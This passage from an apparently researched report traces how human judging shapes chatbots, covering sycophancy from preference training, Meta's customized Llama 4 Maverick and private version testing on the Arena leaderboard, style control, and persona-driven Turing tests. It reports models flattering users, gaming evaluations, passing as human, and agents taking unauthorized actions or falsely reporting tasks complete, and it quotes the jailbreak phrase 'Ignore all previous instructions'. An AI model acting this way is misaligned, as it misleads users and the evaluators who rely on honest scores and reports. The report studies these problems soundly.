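| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
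| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Training on example answers affected the self-image scores much more. The biggest late increase, 11.7 points on opinions for OLMo 3, came from a further stage that rewards answers a program can check.

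The base models' high scores on the first test seem to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models keep their answers. This may be because Yang and colleagues' rebuttals included justifications and citations, while Yao and colleagues' plain objection gave the model no new information. Base models also produced more malformed replies, which makes their scores less certain.

This evidence rules out raters as the only cause of sycophancy. It is consistent with the covariance formula, which describes a change from the model's earlier behaviour. Under the formula, optimization can increase agreement only if the model already agrees some of the time, because in this idealized form it only changes the probabilities of answers the model could already give. Yang and colleagues' mixed results are also consistent with reward models that favour agreement on only a minority of prompts.

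Human preferences may also have affected the earlier stages. Developers often use stronger models to write the example answers, and those models have usually had preference training themselves. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they could not trace this influence. Using a measure of the models' internal activity, they also found that raters' preferred answers expressed sycophancy more strongly than rejected ones. But the example answers expressed it about as strongly on average, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many of them.

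The final scores in the table should not be taken as estimates for the strongest current models, which are far larger and trained differently. But size alone may not solve the problem. When Yao and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, claims in the prompt still shifted their answers about as much.

### People who rate their own conversations

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect of preference training. The researchers trained Llama 3.1, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, on ratings that people around the world had given to chatbots in 2023. They trained one version on everyone's ratings together and another that also adapted to each person. Two years later, 530 of the same people, from 52 countries, talked to both versions, as well as to the original model and a version given a description of the user in its instructions, without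 knowing which was which.

After the first reply, participants chose the personalized model in 32 per cent of trials, the one trained on pooled ratings in 28.5 per cent, the original in 22 per cent and the version with a description in 18 per cent. An AI grader rated the two models with preference training half a point more sycophantic on a scale from 1 to 10. They also did more to form a relationship with the user and gave longer, more specific replies.

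Participants rated more sycophantic conversations higher, even after the researchers controlled for length and the other traits. Each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, so the half-point increase in sycophancy accounts for only about one point of the trained models' four- to six-point advantage over the original. More specific replies account for about twice as much. The trained models were more sycophantic, but they had also improved in ways that gave people good reason to prefer them.

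The participants had written the prompts they rated, which fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture but does not test it, because no independent raters judged the same conversations. Meta had also already given the original Llama preference training, so the experiment measured the effect of an additional round.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. The simulated users favoured sycophantic conversations about as much as the real ones did. Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from rules or AI judges could avoid the biases of human raters, but a model that imitates users seems to reproduce their bias towards sycophancy. A model that judges answers against written principles might do better.

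### Echoing words and echoing beliefs

ELIZA and PC Therapist also repeated back what people had said. They could turn a statement into a question using only its words, and they would have done the same with the opposite statement. Their replies did not claim that what the person said was true.

A sycophantic model responds to what a user's words mean. In one of Sharma and colleagues' examples, a user attributed John Donne's poem "Song" to Sylvia Plath, and the assistant analysed it as Plath's work. The assistant could name Donne when asked who wrote the poem, but it still wrote a new analysis that made the mistake more believable. A sycophantic model can also give two users with opposite opinions new arguments for their own sides.

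A person can also recognize repeated words more easily than a repeated belief. One of the 1991 judges noticed the repetition in PC Therapist's replies, but someone who believes that Plath wrote "Song" would see only a fluent analysis that fits that belief.

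## Public leaderboards: chatbots ranked again by human votes

Since 2023, chatbots have also competed publicly for people's votes. Visitors to a website compare answers from two unnamed models, and the site ranks the models by the results. Like the Loebner Prize, the site has hidden competitors, typed conversations and a published ranking, but voters choose the better answer instead of trying to identify the human.

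The site opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena, and has been called Arena since early 2026. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on votes from the site.

### From votes to scores

A visitor types any prompt, two models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes that people cast after seeing the names do not count.

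A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors that meet in pairs. It gives each chatbot a score s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_A − s_B)/400))

Arena gives each chatbot a single score. A chatbot that leads another by 100 points should beat it 64 per cent of the time. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76 per cent of the time, even if voters have never compared the two directly. Reward models in RLHF use the same formula to relate scores to win rates, on a different scale, but they score single answers rather than whole chatbots.

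Small leads take many votes to confirm. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb that reliably detecting a difference takes about 2.63/d² votes, where d is the gap between the win rate and one half. By this rule, it takes about 730 votes to show that a chatbot that wins 56 per cent of the time is better. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 votes, Lee found that 17.6 per cent were within ten percentage points of an even split.

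### The leaderboard and the Loebner Prize

The five questions from the background section show how much the judging has changed since HeX won in 1996.

| Question | Loebner Prize, 1996 | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges? | Five judges at one event | Any visitor, on a prompt of the visitor's choice |
| What do they score? | How human each hidden party seems | Which of two answers is better |
| Who searches for better outputs? | A programmer or a small team | Companies, by training models and choosing among versions |
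| What can the search see? | Five rankings a year, and transcripts | Scores for unreleased versions, and many of the conversations |
| What did the organizers want? | A measure of progress in AI | An evaluation based on real-world use |

Loebner judges were trying to expose machines, so a fluent, accurate answer could count against a competitor, as it did for the Shakespeare expert in 1991. Arena voters have no reason to penalize knowledge, so a programmer who wants their votes has a good reason to make the chatbot more capable, which was rarely the easiest way to win a Loebner Prize.

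Voters can still be wrong about which answer is better. They often ask about things they don't know, and nobody tells them whether the answer they chose was correct. Their questions also cover some subjects much better than others. Software developers are overrepresented among the site's users, and a published sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

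### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Interconnects' *Llama 4* quotes Meta's announcement, which advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena borrowed its scale from the Elo chess rating system. The 1417 score put the experimental version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

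Users soon noticed that the downloadable model behaved very differently from the one on the leaderboard. Meta had labelled the leaderboard entry "Experimental" but, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, had not mentioned that the results did not apply to the downloadable model.

LMArena responded in a statement, reprinted in Willison (2025), that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, including prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

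LMArena then tested the version people could download. It ranked below several older models from rival companies, such as GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Feedbagel's *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*. In a statement that AI News reprints, a Meta spokesperson described the experimental entry as "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena".

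A Meta vice-president also denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmarks, which would have let the model see test questions in advance. LMArena's accusation was different, because a company can tune a model to please voters without seeing the questions beforehand.

LMArena's rules did not forbid customized versions, and some people may have preferred talking to Meta's. Meta's clearest fault was using the customized version's score to advertise a different version. The episode is weaker evidence that voters were fooled, because nobody published a comparison of the two versions' accuracy.

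### Private tests of many versions

The Maverick entry was one of many that Meta had tried. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined several sources covering two million battles and 243 models. They identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting the leaderboard for questions about images. Google had tested ten in the same period. They found no private tests by academic laboratories.

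LMArena showed voters several versions of a company's chatbot under codenames and gave the company the scores. The company could then release the version it liked best, and the public never saw the others' scores. Singh and colleagues argue that this favoured a few large companies that knew they could test this way. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

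The researchers tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, the best of several versions scored well above the average one, but the paper is inconsistent about the size of the gain, giving about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

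LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies favouritism and disputes how much companies gain by testing many versions of a model. LMArena said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025. It had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It attributed the simulated gains to the spread the researchers had chosen, and estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which it said shrank to zero as new votes came in.

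LMArena also replied that the identical copies' scores were within the expected margin of error. That is right, since by Lee's rule it would take about 4,400 direct votes to confirm a 17-point difference. But a company that is allowed to publish only the higher score can benefit from the error.

### Choosing the best version as optimization

A company that tests many versions and releases the highest-scoring one benefits partly from luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents whose strength is well known, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of 50 equally good versions will, on average, score about 2.2 standard errors too high, or 14 points, which is close to LMArena's estimate of 11. New votes after release correct this error, because the chosen version is unlikely to be as lucky again.

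But the versions may also differ in how much voters like them, and those differences remain as new votes come in. If the versions' true scores follow a bell curve, the best of 27 will average about two standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the company's lasting gain is about 40 points.

LMArena welcomes this gain because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. Whether the gain is good depends on why the winning version wins. Suppose accuracy and a cheerful tone vary independently between versions and affect the score equally. On average, 20 of the winner's 40 extra points will then come from accuracy and 20 from tone. The company has made its model more cheerful without deciding to, and it can't learn from more votes by the same public that half the gain has nothing to do with accuracy.

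A company with 27 versions of a model on the site at once can keep the one that does best, whereas Hutchens could enter only one new program a year. This is best-of-N sampling, which Sharma and colleagues used to select single answers, applied to whole models. It requires no training algorithm and no theory of what voters like.

Companies can also learn from the conversations. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7 per cent. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January 2025.

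To test how much Arena data could help, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model and compared each with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of comparisons, the version with 30 per cent Arena data won 42.7 per cent, and the version with 70 per cent won 49.9 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent respectively, so general knowledge did not improve with the win rate.

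LMArena objected that this experiment used a fixed set of prompts and no human votes. GPT-4o judged the responses. Singh and colleagues note that results on these prompts correlate very highly with the site's rankings, but the experiment shows only that the data improved results with an AI judge.

### Length, formatting and tone

Arena voters tend to prefer longer answers, as did the contest judges for whom Hutchens made HeX talkative, though the site asks voters about quality. LMSYS, the research group that started the site, tried to measure this preference and remove it from the scores in *Does style matter?* (2024).

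Its method, style control, adds terms for length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry formula:

ln(odds that A wins) = (b_A − b_B) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄

Here b is a chatbot's score on a logarithmic scale, each z measures how much more of a feature A's answer has than B's, and each g measures how much that feature affects votes. For length, z depends on the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum, so an answer of 40 tokens counts as much longer than one of 20, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens count as nearly equal. LMSYS then puts the features on a common scale and finds the values of b and g that best fit the votes.

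Length mattered most by far, with a coefficient g of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. One unit of extra length on the common scale raises an even chance of winning to about 56 per cent, equivalent to 43 points on the public scale. After the correction, xAI's Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

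Correcting rankings for style can go too far. LMSYS acknowledges that a longer answer may be better because it explains its reasoning, in which case the formula treats some of the answer's quality as style. Answer lengths were not randomly assigned, so the votes alone cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

Style control also corrects only for features that someone has thought to include. The first version left out emoji and tone, two of the most noticeable traits of the experimental Maverick. Arena later added both, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify each chatbot's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. When Arena corrected for tone and emoji as well as formatting, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell in the ranking, and Anthropic's more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

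Neutral answers lost to answers in every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, probably because some people ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Readers in Saygın's survey took displays of emotion as a sign that the writer was human, and on Arena, emotion seems to help an answer win even when nobody is asking who wrote it.

### Attractive faces

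Similar leaderboards rank image generators by having voters choose between two pictures. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether an attractive face makes a picture seem better. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that a computer had generated every face, though half were real photographs. The participants also rated how attractive each face was.

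Even when both photographs were real, people tended to rank the more attractive face higher. Instructions that asked about image quality rather than aesthetic preference reduced this bias but did not remove it.

The researchers then used these rankings to simulate a leaderboard. They made one team of the less attractive real photographs and another of the more attractive generated faces, and the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead. When they reversed the selection, the real photographs led by only about 12 points, but the gap in attractiveness between the teams was also much smaller. Most prompts on a live leaderboard do not ask for a face, so the effect on actual rankings is probably smaller.

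The bias also carries over into training. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 features of faces one at a time and scored the results with five reward models trained on human choices. For four of the models, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score. The fifth was trained on choices by people whose instructions stressed accuracy and image quality more than personal taste. Image generators optimized for such scores produced younger and more feminine faces, sometimes even when the prompt asked for an unattractive face.

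### Changes by late 2026

LMArena's first changes addressed the complaints about private testing. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 the site has marked a model's score as preliminary if people had tested the model anonymously before release, until enough new votes arrive. New votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but they don't remove the effect of lasting differences in style. Style control had apparently become the usual method by August 2025, since the company announced then that its search leaderboard would not use it while the company studied how style affects search votes.

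Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, closes the loophole that Meta used. A company that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will publish, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Companies may still test several versions privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit, such as three versions at a time, and for the permanent publication of every score, but Arena has adopted neither proposal.

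Arena has also kept finding new biases in its votes. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies, so it added a term to the formula for each bias. The site also removes votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, but Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues found in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) that dishonest voters and companies could still manipulate rankings of this kind.

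Companies still use the leaderboard. In September 2026 Arena added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a version of Gemini 4 to its text rankings. A year earlier Scale AI, which supplies training data, had launched a rival leaderboard with its own style control, described in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Arena sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks, so it has reason both to keep them as customers and to protect its credibility.

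In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. It ranks them partly by what happens during the work, including whether users download the resulting files and whether they have to ask again. In October Arena added an index of failures such as unauthorized actions and false reports that a task is complete.

These measures rely less on which answer a voter likes, but they can also have loopholes. Until the end of September, Arena's score for steerability, or how well a model responds to correction, counted only whether the model fixed a mistake right after the user pointed it out. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right earned none. Arena now scores every reply it can judge, so getting the task right the first time also counts.

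## Personas that excuse mistakes, from Eugene Goostman to GPT-4.5

People who vote on Arena know that both answers come from chatbots, but researchers have also continued to run tests like Turing's, in which a program has to pass for a person. The character the program plays has often decided the result. In 2014, a simple program called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges by posing as a boy who could not be expected to know much. In 2025, researchers reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 fooled most judges when told to act like a young introvert who used slang, and far fewer without that instruction.

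### Eugene Goostman

Eugene Goostman worked much like the early contest programs, using keywords to trigger prewritten replies. It claimed to be a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. At a contest that Kevin Warwick organized in June 2014, ten of the 30 judges took it for a person, and Warwick declared that a program had passed Turing's test for the first time.

Eugene Goostman's persona excused its mistakes, as PARRY's had. A judge could blame ignorance on the boy's age and clumsy sentences on his poor English. The program also avoided questions. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes an analysis of an earlier performance that listed changing the subject, asking questions and joking among the program's "ploys". When Marcus asked whether it read The New Yorker, it said it read so many books that it couldn't remember which ones.

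Some answers were too bad for the persona to excuse, because even a 13-year-old with poor English would have known better. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, the program said it couldn't choose right now and asked where he was from. It also told him that a camel had between two and four legs, and later gave the same answer about an ant. Whalen's janitor persona similarly couldn't excuse the character not knowing his own name.

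Shieber objected that Warwick had confused Turing's test with Turing's forecast that by about 2000 a program would fool 30 per cent of judges for five minutes. He thought ELIZA had arguably fulfilled that forecast decades earlier. To pass the test, a program would have to leave judges doing no better than chance, but two-thirds of Goostman's judges had identified it correctly. The judges also had to hold two conversations at once during the five minutes. One of them, the computer scientist Luke Hunsberger, estimated that this left time for only four or five exchanges with each party.

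### GPT-4.5 against real people

Jones and Bergen (2026) applied the stricter standard in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They first released their results in 2025, then published them with an additional experiment in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2026. Each judge knew they were exchanging messages with one person and one program side by side, and had five minutes to decide which was the person.

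The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each spent four rounds as a judge and four as the hidden person. They played 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages.

The researchers compared two sets of instructions. The basic version told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and included the rules and some recent news. The persona version also told the model to play a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang.

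Judges who cannot tell the program from the person should choose the program about half the time. Careless judges who guess would do the same, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a check, since attentive judges should recognize a program from the 1960s. The table shows how often judges chose each program as the human.

| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
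| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The judges were not simply guessing, since they usually recognized ELIZA. They also chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the actual human in 73 per cent of 254 games, and random choices over that many games would rarely give a figure above 56 per cent.

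Goostman's 33 per cent is not far above ELIZA's 27 per cent with the Prolific participants, although the two events had different judges and rules. GPT-4.5 without the persona would also have met Warwick's standard, even though judges correctly identified it as the machine in nearly two games out of three.

Jones and Bergen then repeated the test with 205 more Prolific participants, who had to talk for the full fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges chose it as the human in 59 per cent of 150 games, which was marginally better than chance. They chose LLaMa-3.1 with the persona 56 per cent of the time and ELIZA 17 per cent.

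The fall from GPT-4.5's 76 per cent to GPT-5's 59 does not show that longer games help judges, because the model also changed. LLaMa-3.1 took part in both experiments, and its figure with Prolific participants fell from 65 to 56 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Judges could not reliably identify either model even with fifteen minutes.

### A trained model with a written character

People designed the character that GPT-4.5 played. In a preliminary study, Jones and Bergen tried five sets of instructions on seven models and kept the instructions and the two models that did best. This is the same procedure as testing several private versions on Arena and releasing the highest scorer. Jones and Bergen then tested their choice in new games, so a lucky result in the preliminary study could not inflate the published figures.

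The persona combines the contest programmers' methods with those of modern AI companies. Like Weintraub or Whalen, the researchers thought up a character that judges might believe, but they did not have to write its replies because the model could generate what such a person would say to almost any message.

Ben Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could seem human but perhaps lacked "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". They usually lost with the basic instructions, even though those instructions gave them the goal. Jones and Bergen argue that needing a persona does not undermine the result. ELIZA also depends on human-written instructions, and developers could train a model to behave this way without any instructions.

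A more recent experiment suggests that a model can also invent the persona. For *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026. They described the experiment to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked it for instructions to make a language model a credible imitator. It proposed a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who writes in incomplete sentences, forgets details, sometimes dodges questions, and avoids lists and constant friendly agreement. The researchers added only that each answer should be about as long as the human's.

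The researchers had predicted that Finnish judges would expose the model, because it had probably seen far less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the written standard. But only 17 of the 36 judges chose correctly, while 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided.

This weakens Bergen's point, though it does not show which change made the difference. GPT-5.2 was a newer model, and the researchers had asked it to plan the imitation before attempting it. They did not test it without the persona. They also did not include a weak program like ELIZA to check whether the judges were paying attention, and 36 games were too few to rule out that the model was somewhat easier or harder to detect than chance. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but a typical judge asked only five questions and also had to answer someone else's.

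### What judges noticed

In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges mostly made small talk. They asked about the other party's day, job or personal details in 61 per cent of games, and about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. In 19 per cent they asked whether the other party was human. Only 12 per cent of games included the questions about knowledge and reasoning that Turing had imagined.

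Writing style, including typing errors, was the most common reason judges gave for their verdicts, at 27 per cent. Another 23 per cent of the reasons concerned the flow of the conversation, such as a party that kept avoiding questions. Many judges had only a feeling they could not explain.

The most successful judges typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. "Ignore all previous instructions" is a common example. These strategies were rare, and the judges who used them may have been better at the game anyway. But Weintraub had also recommended typing gibberish in 1991.

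Asking about the weather or about human experiences was among the least effective strategies. Models are trained on many descriptions of falling in love, for example, so they can easily write another. Verdicts based on missing knowledge were among the most accurate. One judge correctly identified a party as human because it did not know something that any AI should know. In 1991, the Shakespeare expert Cynthia Clay lost votes for knowing too much. Extensive knowledge was a poor reason to suspect a machine then, but language models have made it a much better one.

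Neither knowledge of how language models work nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted who would judge correctly. Undergraduates did better than Prolific participants with almost every strategy, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about campus life and current slang.

Some people chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. HeX's insults had helped it in 1996 because judges expected a machine to be dull. By 2025, people who had used chatbots expected a machine to be polite, so ELIZA's blunt questions could make it seem human, even though the program had not changed since the 1960s.

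Expectations misled the Finnish judges even more clearly. In 23 of their verdicts on individual answers, they cited everyday spoken language as the sign of a person. Two of these verdicts were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided, because the colloquial answers usually came from GPT-5.2. One judge asked what advice each party would give to their ten-year-old self. The model's answer, in casual Finnish with a missing comma, was not to worry so much about what others think. The person recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge took the model for the human because of the missing comma and the casual wording. Judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal life or considered what language models can and cannot do, although these methods were far from reliable.

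### Training a model to seem human

Other researchers have turned the transcripts Jones and Bergen published into a training signal. *HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026) used 557 of the games in which both conversations were reasonably long. The judges' own explanations were often wrong, so the researchers had GPT-5 guess which party was human and explain why. They condensed its 2,735 reasons into 32 statements about how a person writes, and later reduced these to 16.

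A model then rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on every statement, and the researchers fitted a formula that predicted whether the hidden party had really been human:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆a₁₆ + b

Here each a is the rating of a statement, each w is that statement's weight, and b is a constant. The score is the logarithm of the odds that the party is human. The statement about keeping replies brief and casual had the largest weight, 1.37, so one extra point on it multiplies the odds by about 3.9. The statement about small typing errors and informal grammar had a weight of 0.71, so one extra point roughly doubles the odds.

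Some supposedly human traits had negative weights, including slang, playful humour and niche cultural references. This may be because many of the programs in the games had instructions to use slang and internet culture, and used more of both than real people did. But a formula like this can also give misleading weights to traits that tend to appear together, as slang and brevity do.

Hasan and colleagues used the score to rank conversations that language models had written between patients and doctors. They trained seven models, with one to 72 billion parameters, to prefer the higher-scoring conversation in each pair. To test one of the trained models, they had 69 people play a doctor and talk to two chatbots at a time, both playing the same patient. The trained version of Qwen2.5-14B won 62 per cent of its comparisons for seeming more human, the original version won 54 per cent, and GPT-4o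 mini won 34 per cent. These figures cover matches among all three models and count a tie as half a win.

The experiment showed that a developer can reward a model for signs of humanness, including the typing errors that programmers once added by hand. It did not show that training can replace a written character, because the trained model still played one. The largest change after training was that the model's replies became shorter and more casual. Of the 55 participants who explained how they had decided, 22 mentioned brevity.

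### What passing the test proves

Marcus regards the Turing test as a measure of human gullibility. He thinks GPT-4.5's persona was a trick like Goostman's, and that a trained judge with several hours would see through it. As support, he says that ChatGPT lost to ELIZA without the persona, but this is true only of GPT-4o, which trailed ELIZA by about two points. GPT-4.5 scored 36 per cent without the persona, against ELIZA's 23, although the difference was not statistically significant in either group of participants.

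Jones and Bergen agree that superficial tricks can matter, but argue that tricks alone could not produce their result. A program that merely seems plausible may pass when a judge talks only to it. In their test, the judge questions the program and a real person at the same time, so to win most games the program has to seem more human than most of the people it is compared with.

This is a good reply to the claim that the judges would have believed anything, but it does not rule out winning on style. If judges look for typing errors and casual language, a program that supplies more of these than the average person can beat real people without imitating them better in any other way. Jones and Bergen say that the test measures how well a party fits the judge's idea of a human, and that the human participants might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to play a slangy 19-year-old introvert.

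The personas of Goostman and GPT-4.5 also served different purposes. Goostman could not answer ordinary questions, and its persona's age and nationality made the failures look natural. GPT-4.5 could answer most of them, and its persona kept it from sounding like a well-informed assistant. Bergen said the models won because they made mistakes the way a person would. Turing had expected something similar when he imagined a machine that got its sums wrong on purpose.

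Playing a character convincingly for fifteen minutes, whatever the judge asks, is a real ability that Goostman lacked. The models' win rates were probably higher than this ability alone would justify, because the judges relied on style. Whether the persona counts as specification gaming depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure intelligence, the persona raises the score without making the model more intelligent. Jones and Bergen wanted to know whether people can tell the models from humans, so choosing a believable character is part of the skill being tested.

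Their conclusion that the test measures humanlikeness is close to the wider view among researchers. *RogueAI* (2026), a paper on detecting deceptive chatbots, observes that models now routinely pass casual versions of the test but few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence.

### Imitating someone the judge knows

Most of these judges did not know the people they were questioning, so they could compare the program only with their idea of a typical person. Friends of the person being imitated have more to compare it with. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to build five imitations of that person. Some learned the volunteer's style through further training, others looked up relevant old messages before replying, and two did both. The researchers asked people to rank the imitations' replies and the volunteer's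 real ones by how likely each was to be the volunteer's.

Five strangers who had read only a basic profile ranked some of the imitations first at least as often as the real replies. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real replies first most often. The imitations came from a small model with seven billion parameters, and the judges read single replies instead of holding a conversation, so a stronger model might fool friends too.

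Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tried this in live conversation. They built an imitation of the lead researcher with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, by then an old model, and gave it his autobiography, a personality test and access to 434,085 messages from his archive. The judges were his friends, who did not know that an AI was taking part. They chose the AI over another friend pretending to be him in seven of ten games, and chose the researcher over the AI in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the study doesn't show whether the AI was more convincing than a friend or less convincing than the researcher.

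Several friends explained that the style was right but exaggerated, with too many emoji and the same greeting repeated three times. One noticed that the AI wrote "let's gooooo" near the start of a conversation, though the researcher usually saved it for the end. Another called the researcher incompetent and became suspicious when he did not argue back.

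## Where the analogy holds: selection by a judged score

The programs and models described so far work in very different ways. PC Therapist stored jokes, while GPT-4.5 is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text. How people judged them and who improved them are easier to compare, so the table lists the answers to the background section's five questions for eight cases.

| Case | Who judged? | What did they score? | Who searched for better outputs? | What could the search see? | What did the organizers or developers want? |
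|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC Therapist, 1991 | Ten members of the public | How human each hidden party seemed | Joseph Weintraub | The rules, but no past verdicts | A measure of progress in AI |
| HeX, 1996 | Five judges | How human each hidden party seemed | Jason Hutchens | Transcripts of five contests | A measure of progress in AI |
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | Thirty judges | Which party was human | Its programmers | Results of earlier contests | To learn whether a program could pass Turing's test |
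| Grasping robot, 2017 | People watching video clips | Which clip came closer to grasping | A training algorithm | A reward model's scores | A robot that grasps objects |
| Question-answering models, 2024 | People, through reward models | How good an argued answer was | A training algorithm | A score for every answer | Correct answers |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | ChatGPT users, among other signals | Thumbs up or down | OpenAI's training process | A combined reward | Helpful answers without flattery |
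| Experimental Llama 4 Maverick, 2025 | Visitors to Arena | Which answer was better | Meta, choosing among versions | Scores for unreleased versions | An evaluation based on real-world use |
| GPT-4.5 with a persona, 2025 | Students and paid participants | Which party was human | Researchers choosing among instructions and models | Results of a preliminary study | To learn whether people can tell models from humans |

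The score matches the aim most closely in the last case, where the researchers wanted to know exactly what the judges were deciding. The searchers range from one programmer with no data to an algorithm that receives a score for every answer, but each made outputs more common if judges had liked them or seemed likely to.

### Selection without an algorithm

Suppose that every reply a program can give has some share of its output, and that somebody then gives each reply a weight, w. A reply with a weight of 2 becomes twice as common relative to one with a weight of 1. Let g be 1 for replies that have some trait, such as evasiveness, and 0 for the others. The share of replies with the trait then changes by

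Cov(g, w) / (average of w)

The trait spreads if the replies that have it tend to get higher weights. Biologists call this relation the Price equation and use it to describe natural selection. Shapira and colleagues used it to explain sycophancy, with e^(b·r) as the weight. Their derivation depends only on the weights, which can come from a training algorithm, a company or a programmer editing by hand. Their formula exactly describes best-of-N sampling, which involves no training, but real RLHF training only approximates it.

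Shapira and colleagues write only about language models, so applying the formula to contest programmers goes beyond their paper, but the formula does fit what the programmers did. Once Hutchens saw that word-for-word repetition gave programs away, he gave it a weight close to zero, and he raised the weight of long replies. Selection also acted on whole programs. Whalen refused to use non sequiturs and usually finished behind Weintraub, so non sequiturs became common among the winners without either man changing his mind about them.

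### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A contest script answers 20 per cent of messages with an evasive joke and 80 per cent with a straight answer. Judges give the jokes an average score of 0.6 and the straight answers 0.5, because a joke hides the program's failure to understand. After each contest, the author makes higher-scoring replies more common, with an optimization pressure of 5.

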